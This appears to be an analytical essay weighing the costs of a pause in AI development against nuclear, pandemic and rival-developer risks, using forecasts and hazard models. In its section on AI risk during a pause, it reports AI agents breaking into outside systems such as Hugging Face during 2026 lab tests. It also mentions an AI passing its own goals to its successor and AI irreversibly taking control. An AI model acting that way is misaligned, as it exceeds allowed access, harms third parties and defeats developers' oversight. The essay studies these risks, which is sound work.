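If the true hazard is 0.1% a year, someone who supports a one-year pause and assumes the natural rate underestimates the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and the pause is still worthwhile. Someone who makes the same assumption about a hundred-year pause expects it to reduce the risk to 0.08%, but the risk is actually 9.6%, so almost all of the expected benefit does not occur. At this hazard, a pause longer than about 105 years is worse than launching immediately.

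The error grows with time because the omitted hazard accumulates every year, while the transition risk can fall by at most its initial 10 points. The mistake therefore affects long pauses far more, but short ones are also affected unless safety progress is clearly faster than the hazard. At 0.5% a year, the real gain from the first year is less than a tenth of the gain calculated from the natural rate.

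### What one percentage point buys

Under this rule, cutting the transition risk by one percentage point offsets the risk added by roughly 0.01/(*b* − *b*₁) years of waiting. If the avoidable hazard, *b* − *b*₁, were the natural rate of one in a million a year, that would be about 10,000 years. At 0.1% a year, it is about 10 years. A pause of several centuries can therefore look well worthwhile if we assume the first rate, but greatly increase total risk if the second is correct.

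The rate also depends somewhat on how dangerous the transition is at the start. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9% raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, which offsets 11 years of waiting at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Reducing it from 90% to 89% raises the chance of success from 10% to 11%, a relative increase of a tenth, which offsets 95 years. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal therefore have more reason to accept long waits for small improvements than people who put the risk at 10%.

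Bostrom accepted a far longer delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth waiting over 10 million years. The loss from waiting is the stars and energy that go unused while humanity stays on Earth. By his more conservative count, each second's delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes the potential for over ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of what is available, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. A utilitarian who counts future lives should therefore care much more about safety than speed.

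The 2003 calculation replaces *b* − *b*₁ in the rule with about one in a billion a year, which is a thousandth of the natural rate and a millionth of 0.1%. The figure is this low because it counts lost resources and leaves out the chance that something destroys humanity during the delay. Over 10 million years, the natural rate alone would cut the chance of survival to about 1 in 22,000.

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds for existential risk as a whole. If a delay lowers total risk by one percentage point, after subtracting every danger it adds, the lost resources are trivial by comparison. But people cannot use the figure to value a one-point reduction in AI risk alone, because they would still have to subtract the risks added by waiting. The argument also depends, as Bostrom noted in the same paper, on counting people who do not yet exist.

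### Transitions that leave a danger behind

Nuclear weapons fall partly on each side of the distinction. Building the first bombs was a transition, but it left the world with a higher hazard than before, so *b*₁ exceeded *b*. Under the rule, delaying such a technology does not reduce the chance of survival. Existing dangers are a reason to hurry superintelligence only if it would leave the world safer than before, rather than add a permanent new hazard as nuclear weapons did.

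Two participants on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether any technology will do so. One compared humanity to people on a boat who risk falling in while they put up a sail, but are much safer afterwards. The other replied that society has always been in transition, and asked why this transition should be different. This critic thought nuclear weapons are now a permanent risk that rises and falls with geopolitics. The critic also argued that state risk has only grown as technology has advanced, and saw no reason to expect later inventions to be different.

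The defender of the sail comparison agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, but thought that most AI risk comes from the transition. The defender then argued that humanity is very unlikely to have a very long and large future unless some achievable arrangement of society makes risk very low. If such an arrangement exists, the important question is whether people can reach it before a catastrophe. The critic called this all-or-nothing reasoning and asked why the world might not settle at a low but significant level of risk, such as 1%.

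The defender accepted that this could happen and that it would rule out a very large future. The two did not need to resolve the point to judge the timing of a pause. If a superintelligence would cut the yearly hazard from 0.5% to 0.1%, delaying it would still be harmful. The harm from delay depends on the difference of 0.4 percentage points, while the remaining 0.1% affects how much future there is to protect.

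The critic also suggested, and the defender agreed, that a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect as a sudden drop after a transition. This is true for humanity's long-run prospects but not for a pause. If governments reduce their arsenals and societies become more resilient, state risk can keep falling while AI development is paused, which makes waiting less dangerous. A pause delays only the part of the decline that depends on superintelligence, so only that part should count against it.

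Another participant thought that nuclear risk might look like a transition risk over a longer period. Estimates of the area that the world's arsenals could destroy have fallen, and the participant believed that greater wealth has made societies better able to withstand a nuclear war. On this view, the world has spent decades passing through a dangerous period that may eventually end. Whether a risk counts as a state risk or a transition risk then depends partly on the timescale, and a long transition can contain state risks. The defender gave the example of a freak wave that washes someone overboard while the sail is going up.

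Another calculation in the exchange shows how a pure transition risk can look like a state risk. Suppose that putting up the sail carries a 50% risk, that there is almost no other danger, and that nobody knows when the attempt will come. The defender estimated the timing with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not yet happened in a given number of trials. After one century without an attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an attempt in the next century. The risk for that century is half of this, or about 16%.

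In the example, ten years in which everyone leaves the sail alone add no risk. Spreading the 16% evenly over the century makes it look like a state risk of nearly 0.2% a year, and entering that rate as *b* would wrongly imply that ten years of waiting adds almost two percentage points of risk. Entering Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century as *b* would be a similar error, since that total includes AI risk.

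## Nuclear war and engineered pandemics during a pause

Each year of a pause carries risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The best-known estimates of both come from the table of existential risks in Ord's *The Precipice*. The two right-hand columns below show his estimates for the next hundred years as yearly rates and compare them with his rate for natural risk.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Yearly rate | Multiple of the natural rate |
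|---|---|---|---|
| All natural risks except disease | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% | 200 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 340 |
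| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | 340 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% | 1,050 |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 0.182% | 1,820 |

Without AI, the rows add up to about 0.09% a year. More than half of that comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" rows, which have little or no record to examine. Engineered pandemics make up most of the rest.

Nuclear war ranks surprisingly low because, as Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord counts only wars from which humanity never recovers, even after many millennia. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, fifty times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, so he seems to think humanity would never recover from about one such war in fifty.

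### The Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Of these, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts, compared arguments in teams and then revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

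The next table compares the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 with Ord's figures for existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's figures should be somewhat higher even if everyone agreed on the facts, because they include permanent collapse.

| Source of risk | Ord | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% (0.001% a year) | 0.55% (0.007% a year) | 0.074% (0.0009% a year) |
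| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 3.3% (0.034% a year) | 1.01% (0.013% a year) | 0.012% (0.00015% a year) |
| All sources, AI included | 17% (0.18% a year) | 6% (0.08% a year) | 1% (0.013% a year) |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and more than eighty times theirs for pathogens. The superforecasters' yearly rate for pathogens is barely above Ord's rate for natural extinction risk. Ord's own rate for pathogens is over two hundred times the superforecasters'.

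The expert figure for pathogens deserves less trust than its place in the table suggests. According to a report by Bridget Williams and the institute, the organisers classed 14 participants as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and the figure comes from the seven who completed the final survey. The organisers kept this question out of the team discussions for fear that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend their number. They recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, which probably raised the estimates.

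*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the questions people did discuss, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Later events have not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the first 38 questions with known answers, and that a participant's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how worried that person was about risks by 2100.

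The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were a million times lower when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities or already had views on the subject.

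People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Combining the experts' figure for AI with the superforecasters' figures for every other risk makes a pause look safer, relative to AI, than either group thought it was.

### The yearly chance of a nuclear war

Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) starts with a simple base rate. Countries had used nuclear weapons in one war in 74 years, which gives a rate of about 1.4% a year. She puts little weight on this figure because the United States was the only nuclear power in 1945 and had no reason to fear retaliation, whereas leaders today do.

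Near misses provide more data on the risk of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to one. In 1960, an American early warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with "99.9% certainty", and officers eventually realized that the radar had detected the rising moon. In 1961, a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over North Carolina, and one of the bombs completed three of its four arming steps as it fell.

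Such incidents are hard to interpret because they may show either that the world has been lucky or that safeguards work even when a machine or a person fails. Rodriguez notices that in many of the stories, officers look for other evidence of an attack, find none and conclude that the alarm is false. She treats this as very weak evidence that the checks are sound. Governments may also still be keeping recent near misses secret.

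In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman treats near misses as partly completed chains of events that could end in war. He compares them with tyre failures on the Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had burst far more often than those of other airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chances of the last two steps, the fire and the crash, and seen the danger before anyone died.

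For nuclear war, the early steps are crises and false alarms. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain under attack reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used the torpedo. He concludes that the risk of deterrence failing is currently on the order of 1% a year. The Cuban crisis alone would account for 0.5% to 0.8% a year, if such a crisis happens once every 66 years (the length of the record he uses) and Kennedy was right to put the odds of war between one in three and even. But that range rests on a single crisis and on the impression of someone directly involved in it.

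Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, carried the method furthest. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, for one route to war: the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes that the other has attacked. False alarms of type *i* arrive at random at a yearly rate *x*ᵢ. An alarm leads to war only if several further conditions hold, each with its own probability *p*ᵢⱼ. The yearly rate of accidental war is then

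*x* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ × Πⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ),

which means multiplying along each chain and adding up the chains.

The most frequent alarms in the model are low-level ones. The American system produced between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. Most are harmless because operators explain them in time. If an alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve on average and leaders must decide within *w* minutes, the chance that it is still unexplained at the deadline is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). That is 37% when *w* equals *y* and 14% when *w* is twice *y*. The median estimate therefore depends strongly on where submarines are. If both countries credibly kept theirs far from the other's coast, missiles would take longer to arrive, and the estimate would fall from 0.9% a year to 0.3%.

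The weakest estimate is for the last step, the chance that leaders launch once a false alarm reaches them. Since this has never happened, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the number of occasions, *n*, on which it could have happened and did not. The average of the resulting distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), or 10% after eight harmless occasions and 50% before there have been any. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which probably overstates the danger at this step, although the model also leaves out many other ways a war could begin.

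The median result is 0.9% a year and the mean is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If a mistaken launch is possible only during a crisis, the median drops to 0.3% a year. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any one value.

Surveys mostly give lower figures. In 2015, a panel of 50 national security experts gave a median of about 5% for a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within 20 years, or 0.24% a year. Unpublished 2018 forecasts from Good Judgment Inc.'s superforecasters imply only 0.01% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, though they covered less than three years. Rodriguez, who draws on both, estimates 0.38% a year for such a war and 1.1% for any nuclear war. A simple average of the fault tree's 0.9% and the other two figures, 0.24% and 0.01%, also gives 0.38%, and more than three-quarters of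 it comes from the fault tree.

A larger survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The experts thought the danger was spread fairly evenly over five theatres: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Estimates that consider only the United States and Russia may therefore miss much of the danger.

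| Estimate | What it counts | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical base rate | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | 1.4% |
| Hellman | Failure of nuclear deterrence | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 0.38% |
| *Century of Nuclear Peace*, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
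| *Century of Nuclear Peace*, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
| Persuasion Tournament, experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.11% |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.05% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.05% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Nuclear war, at around 3% a century | 0.03% |

Part of the spread comes from definitions, since wars that kill a tenth of humanity are rarer than nuclear launches. The rest is disagreement that the evidence can't resolve, because nuclear powers have never fought each other on this scale. Official bodies are not obviously better at estimating the risk. RAND, the policy research organisation, found that the United States does not appear to have a method it uses consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Estimates made during a crisis deserve particular caution. When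 Russia bombarded Kyiv in October 2022, some commentators put the chance of nuclear war at 10% to 25%, and Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* judged that some of these figures were probably inflated to push policymakers to act.

### From war to extinction

Famine would probably kill more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, and temperatures and rainfall could fall far enough to kill most crops. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, based on modelling by Xia and colleagues (2022), whose worst case has 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Rodriguez estimates that a war between the United States and Russia would cause 5.5 billion deaths from famine on average.

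These numbers depend on how many warheads explode and where, how much of each city burns, how high the smoke rises and what governments do about food. Some researchers doubt that the effect on the atmosphere would be so severe. Shulman expects fewer warheads, less cooling and more success with emergency food than Rodriguez does, but still estimates billions of deaths. In the Persuasion Tournament, some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few suspected that some of the research was partly advocacy for disarmament, though one team said it could not tell whether the campaigning had led to the alarming models or the models had led to the campaigning.

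Even under the worst of these estimates, more than 2 billion people would survive. A war between the great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and Arctic settlements and isolated Pacific islands are unlikely targets. Ord has said he knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows for pathways that nobody has worked out.

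People disagree about how much to allow for these risks. One critic of Ord's figure, who extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars, estimates the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. Another writer replied that a number so low requires extreme confidence in the model behind it. The reply seems right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true rate is Ord's 1 in 100,000 a year, the weighted average is about 1 in 10 million, some 17,000 times the critic's figure. The critic objected that a model's surprising predictions are a reason to give it little weight. That can justify a weight below 1%, but hardly one small enough to keep the average in the trillionths.

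The tournament gives a rough estimate for the second step, the chance that a nuclear catastrophe ends in extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, which implies that about one catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, close to Ord's one in fifty. The experts' figures, 8% and 0.55%, imply about one in 15. These ratios are crude because they divide one group median by another, and the middle forecaster may differ between the two questions. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives about 0.001% a year with Ord's figures. Combining Rodriguez's 0.38% with the experts' one in 15 gives about 0.025%, which is probably too high because some of her wars would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. The direct nuclear contribution to the hazard of waiting is then somewhere between 10 and 250 times Ord's natural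 rate.

The risk of extinction from nuclear war may be lower for a short pause. The superforecasters' median for nuclear extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or about one in a million a year, the same as the natural rate. Their figures for the second half of the century imply an annual risk ten times that. They did not expect catastrophic wars to become more frequent, so they seem to have expected later wars to be deadlier. However, people are bad at distinguishing between probabilities this small.

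Larger arsenals would be one reason. Stockpiles had been falling since 1986, but in a talk in early 2024 Ord judged that they would most likely start to grow, perhaps by a lot. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. Replacing it would require negotiations between governments on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. In 2022, superforecasters expected the world's stockpiles to grow only mildly, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. More warheads would not necessarily make war more likely, but they would weaken the argument that some people would survive one, because that argument is based on what current arsenals can do.

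Ord therefore thinks that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote his book. Besides the treaty, he pointed to the invasion of Ukraine, which brought the nuclear powers closer to war than he had foreseen. He also pointed to the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding work on nuclear arms reduction. The foundation had provided about 45% of the funding for that work. Ord gave no new estimate of the risk. His estimates are mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and he thinks none of them has changed by that much.

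### Accidents and attacks with engineered pathogens

A dangerous pathogen could escape from a laboratory by accident or be released deliberately. Scientists continue to modify pathogens to spread more easily, kill more often or resist treatment, usually to understand them. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, and Ord thinks the record is worse than most people realise. He considers it very plausible that Covid came from a laboratory accident, and says credible investigations of its origin are about evenly split.

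Many countries ran bioweapons programmes in the twentieth century, and armies used biological weapons in both World Wars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but failed because it lacked the technology and expertise. Shulman and Thornley argue that this is becoming less of an obstacle, since a significant number of people can now cause a biological catastrophe and the number is likely to grow. A pause on training larger AI models would not stop that growth, although AI may affect its speed.

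The tournament's participants disagreed about how much these facts matter. Some thought governments and terrorists would have little use for a weapon they cannot aim and that may kill their own side, when bombs and bullets are easier to control. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want an engineered pathogen as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill everyone. They also disagreed about the biology. Rabies and septicaemic plague kill almost everyone who catches them and goes untreated, and Covid reached almost every community, but nobody knows how hard it would be to build one pathogen that does both.

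Published estimates of the risk to humanity's survival reflect these disagreements.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% |
| Survey at a conference on global catastrophes, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 2.05% |
| Persuasion Tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction by 2100 | 1.01% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2021 | Population falls by over 95% by 2100 | 0.17% |
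| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.012% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | 0.01% |

The highest figure is about 330 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) alone got answers orders of magnitude apart using three methods: an expert survey, an estimate built up from laboratory accidents, and an extrapolation from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. A calculation from accidents needs the yearly number of escapes, the chance that an escape becomes a global pandemic, and the chance that such a pandemic kills everyone. There is some evidence for the first two but none for the third, and changing the third from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the answer a hundredfold. A survey avoids this calculation by asking people to guess the result.

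In the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons, but their totals were far apart. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect the total with its parts, or that the experts had in mind routes that the questions did not cover, such as release of a pathogen by an AI. In the second case, part of the experts' figure for pathogens is AI risk, which a pause might reduce, so it would be a mistake to count the whole figure as risk from waiting.

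Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, but they may turn out to be the worst danger of all. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to infect or eat them. The scientists thought that creating mirror bacteria would take at least another decade and large investments. Mirror bacteria therefore add almost nothing to the risk during a two-year pause, but they could add a good deal to the later years of a thirty-year pause if people ignore the warning. A constant yearly rate, like the 0.034% derived from Ord's table, cannot show this possible increase over time.

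Defences against pandemics also change. Before Covid, developing a vaccine usually took many years, but in 2020 several were ready within a year. Ord is encouraged by this, as well as by cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water. These defences work against both natural and engineered diseases. But he was disappointed by spending on preparation for the next pandemic, and he expects language models to increase the number of people who could make a pathogen. He calls the overall change in pandemic risk mixed. A long pause would give both the defences and the techniques they defend against time to spread.

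### Mistaking a catastrophe for extinction

The simple argument for a pause is wrong to count only natural risk, but it is also wrong to treat the chance of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic as the chance of extinction. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and one nuclear war in fifty is an existential catastrophe, the rate to use in the comparison is 0.02% a year. In the earlier worked example, where the risk from superintelligence starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year, a rate of 1% would rule out any pause, while a rate of 0.02% would justify one of more than sixty years.

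Two published estimates are easy to confuse because both come to about 17%. Shulman and Thornley calculate that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry at least a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the next century, while Ord puts total existential risk at 1 in 6. Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills at least 5 billion people, so they include Ord's 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's total includes only the 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war, but it also covers several dangers that Shulman and Thornley leave out.

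The gap between catastrophe and extinction is even wider for pandemics. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1.8% chance that pathogens would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, 150 times the chance they gave to extinction from pathogens. Metaculus forecasts imply a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the world's population by at least 10% within a five-year period. Treating that 7.6% as extinction risk would give a figure more than twice Ord's estimate, the highest in the table.

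Even a war that humanity survives could kill billions of people, and those deaths count heavily in any decision that gives weight to people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more to prevent such disasters even if future generations do not matter. But someone who counts these deaths against a pause should also count the deaths that AI could cause short of extinction, as well as deaths from non-extinction disasters in the years after AI arrives. Otherwise the comparison includes every disaster on one side but only the worst ones on the other.

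### How a survivable catastrophe could end a pause

A pause would depend on rival governments cooperating under a treaty, and a war or pandemic could break that treaty even if most people survived. If China and the United States went to war, each would expect the other to resume AI development, and each would have strong military reasons to resume first. A war elsewhere could also break the treaty, more slowly, if it drew in the countries that enforce it.

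During a severe pandemic, inspectors might be unable to travel. With millions of people dying, governments might also grant exemptions for AI that might help find a treatment, then find those exemptions hard to withdraw. Ord concludes from Covid that people unite around a common threat for only a few months before they split again along national and political lines.

Events far smaller than a global catastrophe could have these effects, and they are more frequent. Participants in the tournament most often put the historical rate of epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though most thought better medicine had since lowered it. Experts put the chance of a nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths at 0.25% a year. Adding the historical epidemic rate gives nearly 0.6% a year, or close to 6% over a ten-year pause. Some agreements would survive such an event, but the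 figure leaves out conventional wars, which would cause others to fail.

A survivable catastrophe that ends a pause adds existential risk if it makes the later launch of superintelligence more dangerous. Let *q* be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, and let *d* be how much higher the risk from the launch would be afterward than under the conditions in which the pause began. Each extra year of waiting adds about *q* × *d*. If *q* is 0.25% and *d* is 10 percentage points, that is 0.025% a year. Both numbers are only illustrative, but the result is 25 times Ord's rate for nuclear war and nearly as large as his rate for engineered pandemics. Someone who thinks nuclear war could never cause extinction could therefore still have good reason to worry about one during a pause.

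The increase *d* might also be negative. A large war could destroy chip factories and data centres and delay superintelligence by decades, even if the treaty collapsed, and the survivors might use the time well. It seems more likely that they would be poorer, more hostile and less careful. But nobody has tested that assumption, and it matters more here than the precise chance of war.

Governments could reduce this risk while the pause lasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, participants believed that six policies, including a crisis communication network and reviews of the safeguards on nuclear weapons, would together halve the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. With the illustrative numbers above, halving *q* would reduce annual existential risk by 0.0125 percentage points, more than twelve times the direct annual risk from nuclear war in Ord's table.

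## AI risk that continues during a pause

Some of the danger from AI would remain during a pause. People would still use existing systems, and developers outside the pause could build superintelligence first. Chips and methods would probably keep improving, so AI might advance abruptly once development resumed.

### Systems already in use

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, got into outside organisations' computers during tests by AI laboratories. In the best-known case, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of these incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, but they show that AI can already act outside the limits its developers set.

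In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan applies the distinction between state and step risk to AI itself. A pause stops the step hazard of training stronger models, while the state hazard of models already in use continues. With *F*, *h* and *k* as before, *F*′ the speed at which capability rises and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard per month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × *e*^(−*S*).

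During a pause *F*′ is zero, so only the state hazard *h* remains. It shrinks as researchers add to *S*, and each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves *h*.

The model covers a future period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, including the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier. The group defines catastrophe as AI irreversibly taking control. The chance would fall to about 40% if the government capped each company's risk on the advice of outside assessors. The group offers these numbers as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment will be.

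Gan adds his own assumptions that state and step hazard each make up half of the danger, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which AI crosses in the last three months. To estimate how much safety research achieves, he treats the government cap as equivalent to a one-year pause and calculates the rate of learning that would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. At that rate, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The benefit of a pause in the model therefore comes from a judgment about how much regulation would reduce the risk, so the results are not independent evidence that a pause would help.

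Under a policy Gan calls learn-then-replay, the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research for a year and does not advance capability. It then follows the original development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so keeping the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers get no service for 30 months.

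The 8% figure applies if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the fitted rate. Gan calls this level the productivity bound because it is the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 5%. At the fitted rate, the policy leaves a risk of 2%.

The year of waiting accounts for a little over one percentage point of the 8% under the model's formulas. That is more than ten times the yearly total for all the non-AI risks in Ord's table. But the figure depends heavily on the model's 75% risk at full speed, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, every hazard in the model would be about thirteen times smaller, and the year of waiting would add about 0.1%, roughly as much as Ord's non-AI risks together. A pause today would also hold AI below the model's starting level, which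 members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to reach between 2027 and 2030, based on their median estimates. The state hazard would presumably be lower at today's level, but the model has no figure for it.

The later a pause begins, the more dangerous it is to wait. Gan's state hazard, the danger of a system in use, is about 0.2% a month at the start of the period. At the end of a full-speed run it is 0.60 a month, which means about a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month of a pause. Bostrom thinks a pause should come late, once AGI exists, but he has in mind a system that researchers study under controlled conditions before its full release, so these figures count against his view less than they seem to. The AI Futures Project likewise separates halting development from withdrawing a model. If a company catches its AI trying to pass its own goals to the next model, the group wants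 the company to take that AI out of use until it has good safeguards. How much hazard would remain depends on whether developers can confine the AI while they study it, and the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

The model's state hazard depends only on capability, not on how many copies of an AI are running. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers. They would then run many more copies of existing models, each of which could do harm or be misused. Gan assumes that this pause would also halve the usual growth rate of safety knowledge, whereas moving the freed computing power into safety research would more than double it.

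In this model, Gan represents the rival only by limiting delay to one year, which is how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

### Developers who do not pause

Suppose developers outside the pause have a 10% chance each year of building superintelligence, and that doing so would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. The risk from these developers during the pause would then be about 3% a year, over thirty times Ord's estimate of the yearly risk from everything other than AI.

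Only part of this is a cost of pausing, because the paused developers would have taken a risk too. Let *u* be the outsiders' yearly chance of finishing, *p*ᵤ the risk that their launch ends in catastrophe, and *p* the risk if the paused developers launched today. If the first launch settles the matter, a further year of waiting costs about

*u* × (*p*ᵤ − *p*).

When *p* is 10%, each year of the pause adds 2 percentage points of risk. When *p* is 30%, it adds none, since the world faces the same risk whoever launches. Entering the whole 3% as the hazard *b* in the earlier rule for when to launch would be a mistake, because in seven cases out of ten the outsiders' launch succeeds and the wait ends well.

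The table shows the best delay if safety work lowers the paused developers' risk by 5% a year, the outsiders' risk stays at 30% and there are no other dangers. All of these numbers, including the 10% and the 30%, are illustrative.

| Outsiders' yearly chance of finishing | Risk if the paused developers launch now | Best delay | Total risk with that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | none | 10% |
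| 10% | 30% | 8 years | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 14 years | 8% |
| 1% | 30% | 36 years | 13% |

Cutting the outsiders' yearly chance from 10% to 1% makes a long pause worthwhile even for developers who start out fairly safe. If the outsiders also learn from published safety research, their risk falls, which makes waiting less risky still. But people who fear that a rival government would use an aligned superintelligence to rule everyone permanently should count that as an existential catastrophe, which raises *p*ᵤ.

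### How long a lead lasts

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by using algorithms discovered in the United States and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and they would have less and less to copy during a halt.

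Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a follower catches up with a leader. The follower advances through its own research and also closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. That share falls as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the parameters to reproduce the AI Futures Project's figures, so the model shows how both figures could be true but adds no evidence that they are. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

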